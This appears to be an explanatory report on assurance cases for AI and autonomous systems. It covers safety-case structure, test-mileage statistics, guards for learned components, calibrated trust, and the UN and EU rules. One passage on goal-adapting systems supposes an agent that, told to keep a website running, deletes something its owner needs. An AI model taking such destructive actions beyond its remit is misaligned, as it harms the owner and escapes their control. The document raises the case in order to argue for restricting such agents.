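An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides it into claims, evidence and argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument supports each larger claim with smaller claims or with evidence, step by step, up to the top claim.

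In an invented example, the grocery company wants to show that its robot stops in time for people in its path. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and operates in one district, only during the day.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot stops before touching a person in its path in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. |
| Claim 1 | It detects the person at least 3 metres ahead in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. |
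| Evidence for claim 1 | It did so in all of 3,000 trial approaches. |
| Claim 2 | Once it has detected a person, it stops within 2.1 metres, even on wet paving. |
| Evidence for claim 2 | In tests it took 0.4 seconds to react and then slowed by 0.75 m/s every second. |
| Argument | A robot that sees a person at 3 metres and stops within 2.1 has 0.9 metres to spare. |
| Assumptions | Nobody steps out less than 2.1 metres ahead. The people in the trials resemble the people in the district. The paving is never more slippery than in the tests. |

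The robot covers 0.6 of the 2.1 metres during its reaction time (1.5 × 0.4) and the other 1.5 metres while braking (1.5² / (2 × 0.75)). The trials support the first claim because a robot that missed one person in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss.

The case is easier to challenge when it is written out like this. If all the people in the trials were standing adults, the trials provide little evidence about someone lying on the ground, as the woman in front of the Cruise robotaxi was. A child who runs out from behind a gravestone would violate the first assumption. The company would then have to slow the robot down near gravestones, keep it off the forecourt, or admit in the top claim that the case does not cover such a child. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to examine a case this way before anyone relies on it.

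The example also leaves open whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable. A fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a week could fail to stop in time on about ten of them. Most people would step aside, but the company would need further claims about how often they do and how badly a slow robot can hurt those who don't.

Bloomfield and Rushby list three checks for the software behind the claims. The specification must meet the requirements, the program must meet the specification, and anything in the program that does not come from the requirements must be harmless. The third check might cover the unused functions of a software library. It is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can tell which parts came from the requirements.

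### The York method and UL 4600

Engineers need some way to find the claims that a case ought to contain. The University of York's method for autonomous systems, set out by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, has eight stages. Each produces part of the argument. For the delivery robot they might look like this:

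1. **Operating context:** Describe the district, the hours and the people the robot will meet.
2. **Hazardous scenarios:** Work out which of its decisions could hurt someone, and in what situations.
3. **Safe operating concept:** Decide how it will stay safe in those situations, for example by slowing down where it cannot see far.
4. **Safety requirements:** Turn this concept into requirements for the cameras, the software and the brakes.
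5. **Design:** Show that the design meets the requirements at each level of detail.
6. **Hazardous failures:** Find out how the parts could fail and what would follow.
7. **Operation outside the context:** Decide what it should do if it ends up in a street, or in weather, that the case does not cover.
8. **Verification:** Gather the evidence that the finished robot meets its requirements.

The seventh stage matters most in an open context. A description of the district will always be incomplete, so the robot needs to detect when conditions fall outside the description and respond reasonably. Detection is the harder part, because a robot can check its position against a map, but that check won't detect a carnival on a familiar street. York's companion method for parts that use machine learning covers the choice of training data and the testing of the trained model.

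UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It lists the topics that the case must address but does not prescribe tests or a pass mark. If a company thinks a topic does not apply to its product, it must explain why in the case. Somebody independent must then assess the case. *Assured Autonomy* names UL 4600 among the standards that emphasise explicit feedback on gaps in coverage.

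A list of topics helps most with hazards that engineers elsewhere have already met. Such a list would probably have prompted the grocery company to think about bicycles, but it cannot include a hazard that its drafters never thought of. Neither the York method nor UL 4600 sets an acceptable level of risk. The independent assessor is important because a company that writes its own safety case has an interest in being convinced by it.

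### Why test driving is not enough

A simpler approach would be to drive the cars until their safety record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far they would have to go. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of no death in m miles would be

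e^(−1.09 × m / 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% when m is about 275 million. A company whose cars cover that distance without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Driving 100 million miles without a death would be much weaker evidence, because cars no safer than human drivers would do so about a third of the time. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the company recalled their software.

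The table also gives the distances for stricter targets, and the time 100 cars would take to cover each distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| Claim to be shown with 95% confidence | Miles without a death | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 275 million | About 12.5 years |
| Ten times safer | 2.75 billion | About 125 years |
| A hundred times safer | 27.5 billion | About 1,250 years |

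One death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Safe cars can also fail the test. A car as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Larger fleets have made the first target easier to reach. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an estimate that China and the United States together had 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025. If these all ran the same software day and night, they would cover 275 million miles in about eight weeks. But they belong to several companies with different software. They are also already on public roads, so the evidence would arrive too late to inform the decision to release them.

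After a software change, the miles driven with the old version count towards the new one only if engineers can argue, from evidence other than mileage, that the change did not make driving more dangerous. Engineers can also learn little from miles on dry, sunny streets about how safely a car drives in snow. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can compare its cars' injury rate with that of human drivers after a few million miles, but a car that causes fewer minor injuries than people do might still cause more deaths.

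The stricter targets matter because the public may not accept cars that are only a little safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near good enough. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

Aircraft makers face an even harder problem, because a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. That means a rate of about one in a billion hours. After n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Showing the required rate by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

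Aircraft makers get around this because they know why their systems should work. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if thorough analysis has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault, n hours of failure-free testing justify confidence in roughly another 10n hours of operation. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of such testing are enough to begin. The record from that year justifies flying a larger fleet in the next.

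The first step in this reasoning requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned parts may not qualify, because training produces behaviour that nobody can fully explain. A developer can still start with a small fleet and expand it gradually, but without strong prior confidence, each year without incident justifies much less expansion.

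### Guard the learned parts or make them trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to deal with learned parts. They favour the dependability perspective, in which engineers rely on these parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that they can fully analyse, such as safety monitors that can take over from AI pilots. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the learned parts themselves by developing, analysing, testing or restricting them.

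The best argument for guards is that safety then doesn't depend on the part of the system people understand least. This is why the X-62A's engineers could change their AI pilots overnight. A simple guard can also be analysed so thoroughly that a modest amount of testing provides strong evidence.

The best argument against a simple guard is that it is hard to recognise people without machine learning, even though a rule against hitting them is easy to write. A simple guard may also restrict the robot too much. Suppose the delivery robot's guard uses a distance sensor that needs no machine learning but detects objects only up to one metre ahead. To stop within one metre on wet paving, the robot would have to travel at no more than 0.96 metres per second, so its trips would take more than 50% longer. It would also stop for overhanging hedges. The camera's learned software detects people at 3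 metres and allows 1.5 metres per second, but the assurance case then depends on that software.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers need both approaches, with a range of mixtures between them. A guard that uses some machine learning can have a simpler guard of its own, and that guard another, until the last one uses no machine learning. Adding guards helps only if the last one can act in time. If the robot travelled at 1.5 metres per second and its camera missed someone, the distance sensor would slow it only to about 1.3 metres per second before it hit them.

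How much to trust a learned component may therefore depend on the harm its errors could cause. A slow robot that might bump into someone's shin can rely more on its camera than a robotaxi can, because the company can learn from a few of the robot's mistakes without anyone being seriously hurt.

Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, would not use systems that adapt their own goals for safety tasks. An assurance case begins with a claim about what the system is for, so a system that can replace its goal can make the whole case irrelevant. The delivery robot that crosses the forecourt would pass this test, because it changes its route but keeps its destination. Many agents are harder to classify. An agent told to keep a website running may set itself the goal of freeing disk space and then delete something its owner needs. Restricting what such agents can do may be more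 practical than deciding what counts as a new goal.

### Reliance that matches what a system can do

Even a sound assurance case does not protect people who rely on a system for something the case does not cover. Users therefore need calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches what the system can do. *Assured Autonomy* warns that people will mistrust a system, trust it too much or stop using it if it is unreliable, lacks transparency or behaves in ways they do not expect. It recommends giving users some idea of why a system makes its decisions, so that they can tell when to override it.

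A supervisor needs more than an average success rate to decide which of a system's decisions to check. Suppose a refund agent handles 1,000 claims, of which 800 are simple and 200 disputed. It is right on 99% of the simple claims and 70% of the disputed ones, or 93% overall. The overall figure gives a supervisor no reason to check one claim before another, but a supervisor who knows both rates can check the 200 disputed claims and find up to 60 of the 68 errors.

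Seeing a system fail does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people, half of them badly. Minutes later they set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 people followed the robot's directions, including those it had just guided badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the way they had come in.

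Only 13 people were in the group that had seen the robot fail, so the result is compatible with as many as one person in five refusing to follow the robot. People in a study may also trust the researchers to keep them safe. By contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. The reactions may differ because the forecasters had time to compare results, while people in a smoky corridor had to decide at once.

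Explanations do not reliably solve the problem either. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested teams of people and AI systems on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. When the AI explained its recommendations, people accepted them more often whether they were right or wrong, so their trust increased without becoming better calibrated. A warning that the agent is often wrong about disputed claims would probably help the supervisor more than a fluent justification of each decision.

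### What reopens the argument after release

An assurance case depends on its assumptions, so a company has to keep checking them for as long as the system is in use. Several kinds of change can invalidate parts of the robot's case.

| What changes | Example | What the company must argue again |
|---|---|---|
| The software | An update changes how the robot recognises people. | The detection claim, with new trials |
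| The machine | A heavier basket reduces braking on wet paving to 0.5 m/s². | The stopping claim: the distance rises from 2.1 to 2.85 metres, leaving 15 centimetres to spare. |
| The place | The company expands to a district with steep cobbled lanes. | The assumptions about grip and about how suddenly people appear |
| The surroundings | A new kind of scooter becomes popular. | Whether the people in the trials still resemble those in the street |
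| The staff | Each remote worker now looks after twice as many robots. | Every claim that relies on a quick human answer |
| The record | The robot detects people late more often than the case allows. | The detection claim, even if nobody has been hurt |

Late detections are useful because they are far more common than injuries. The robot's case allows one late detection in 1,000 approaches, or ten a week for a fleet that makes 10,000. If the company logs 20 in one week, it has good reason to doubt the claim, because a fleet that met it would have 20 or more in a week only about 0.3% of the time. UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators and ties them to the claims in the case. The company should decide beforehand what it will do when an indicator passes its limit, such as slowing the fleet down or taking it off the streets.

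An indicator works only if the robot records the failures that the indicator is meant to count. If the camera misses a person entirely, the log will not show a late detection. The company needs a second source of data, such as another sensor, complaints from residents, or staff reviews of sampled video.

A well-organised case limits the work a change creates. A new basket affects braking but not the camera, so the detection trials remain valid. But retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. The company may also not notice some changes, such as a provider replacing a language model without announcing it.

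### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have begun to write this approach into law. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The drafts relied more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which includes reports of the forum's meetings.

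Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the draft rules, which require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Authorities review the safety case and check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report significant safety events. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data for the authorities, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

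The benchmark clearly rules out driving on after a collision without checking, as the Cruise robotaxi did. Other cases need interpretation because careful drivers differ, as do customs between countries. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the benchmark. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows that the proposal would permit different methods, including comparison with a model driver and rules about behaviour.

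The rules exist in two versions because they come under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which covers the EU, Japan and other countries, they are binding on countries that apply them, and each country recognises the others' approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, they are a template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and may conclude that it cannot. Inside Global Tech noted in May that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force.

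UN News reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, but the binding version takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous.

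### Consistency under the EU's AI Act

In the EU's AI Act, Article 15 comes closest to a legal duty of repeatability. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

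The duty concerns the level of performance and does not require identical outputs. A system could word its assessments differently on each run and still comply if it stayed equally accurate, but repeating the same wrong answer might not be enough. It is harder to judge a system whose average accuracy is steady but which accepts an applicant on one run and rejects her on the next. The text does not specify how much of this variation is compatible with an appropriate level of robustness.

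The duty does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Cars mostly fall outside Article 15 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle approval rules. An agent that only handles refunds is probably not high-risk.

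### Who pays when the product is defective

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must now also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release and the effect of updates under the manufacturer's control.

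Software now counts as a product. A manufacturer may therefore remain liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it controls the updates or the machine learning, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. A company therefore has a legal reason to recheck an assurance case after every important update.

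The directive makes some defects easier to prove. A court presumes that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to. Complete logs and a sound assurance case would help the company try to rebut this presumption. The company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The parties could dispute whether hazards such as the blind area in front of the Cruise robotaxi were discoverable.

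Many losses caused by software agents fall outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. A pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi could claim for her injuries, but a user whose agent bought unwanted eggs could not recover the $31.43. The directive covers the destruction of data unless the data was used exclusively for professional purposes, so a company that lost its business database would have to rely on its contract or on national law. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

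Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day, and ten other countries had published drafts, some of which interpreted the text differently. The European Commission withdrew a separate planned directive on AI liability in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).
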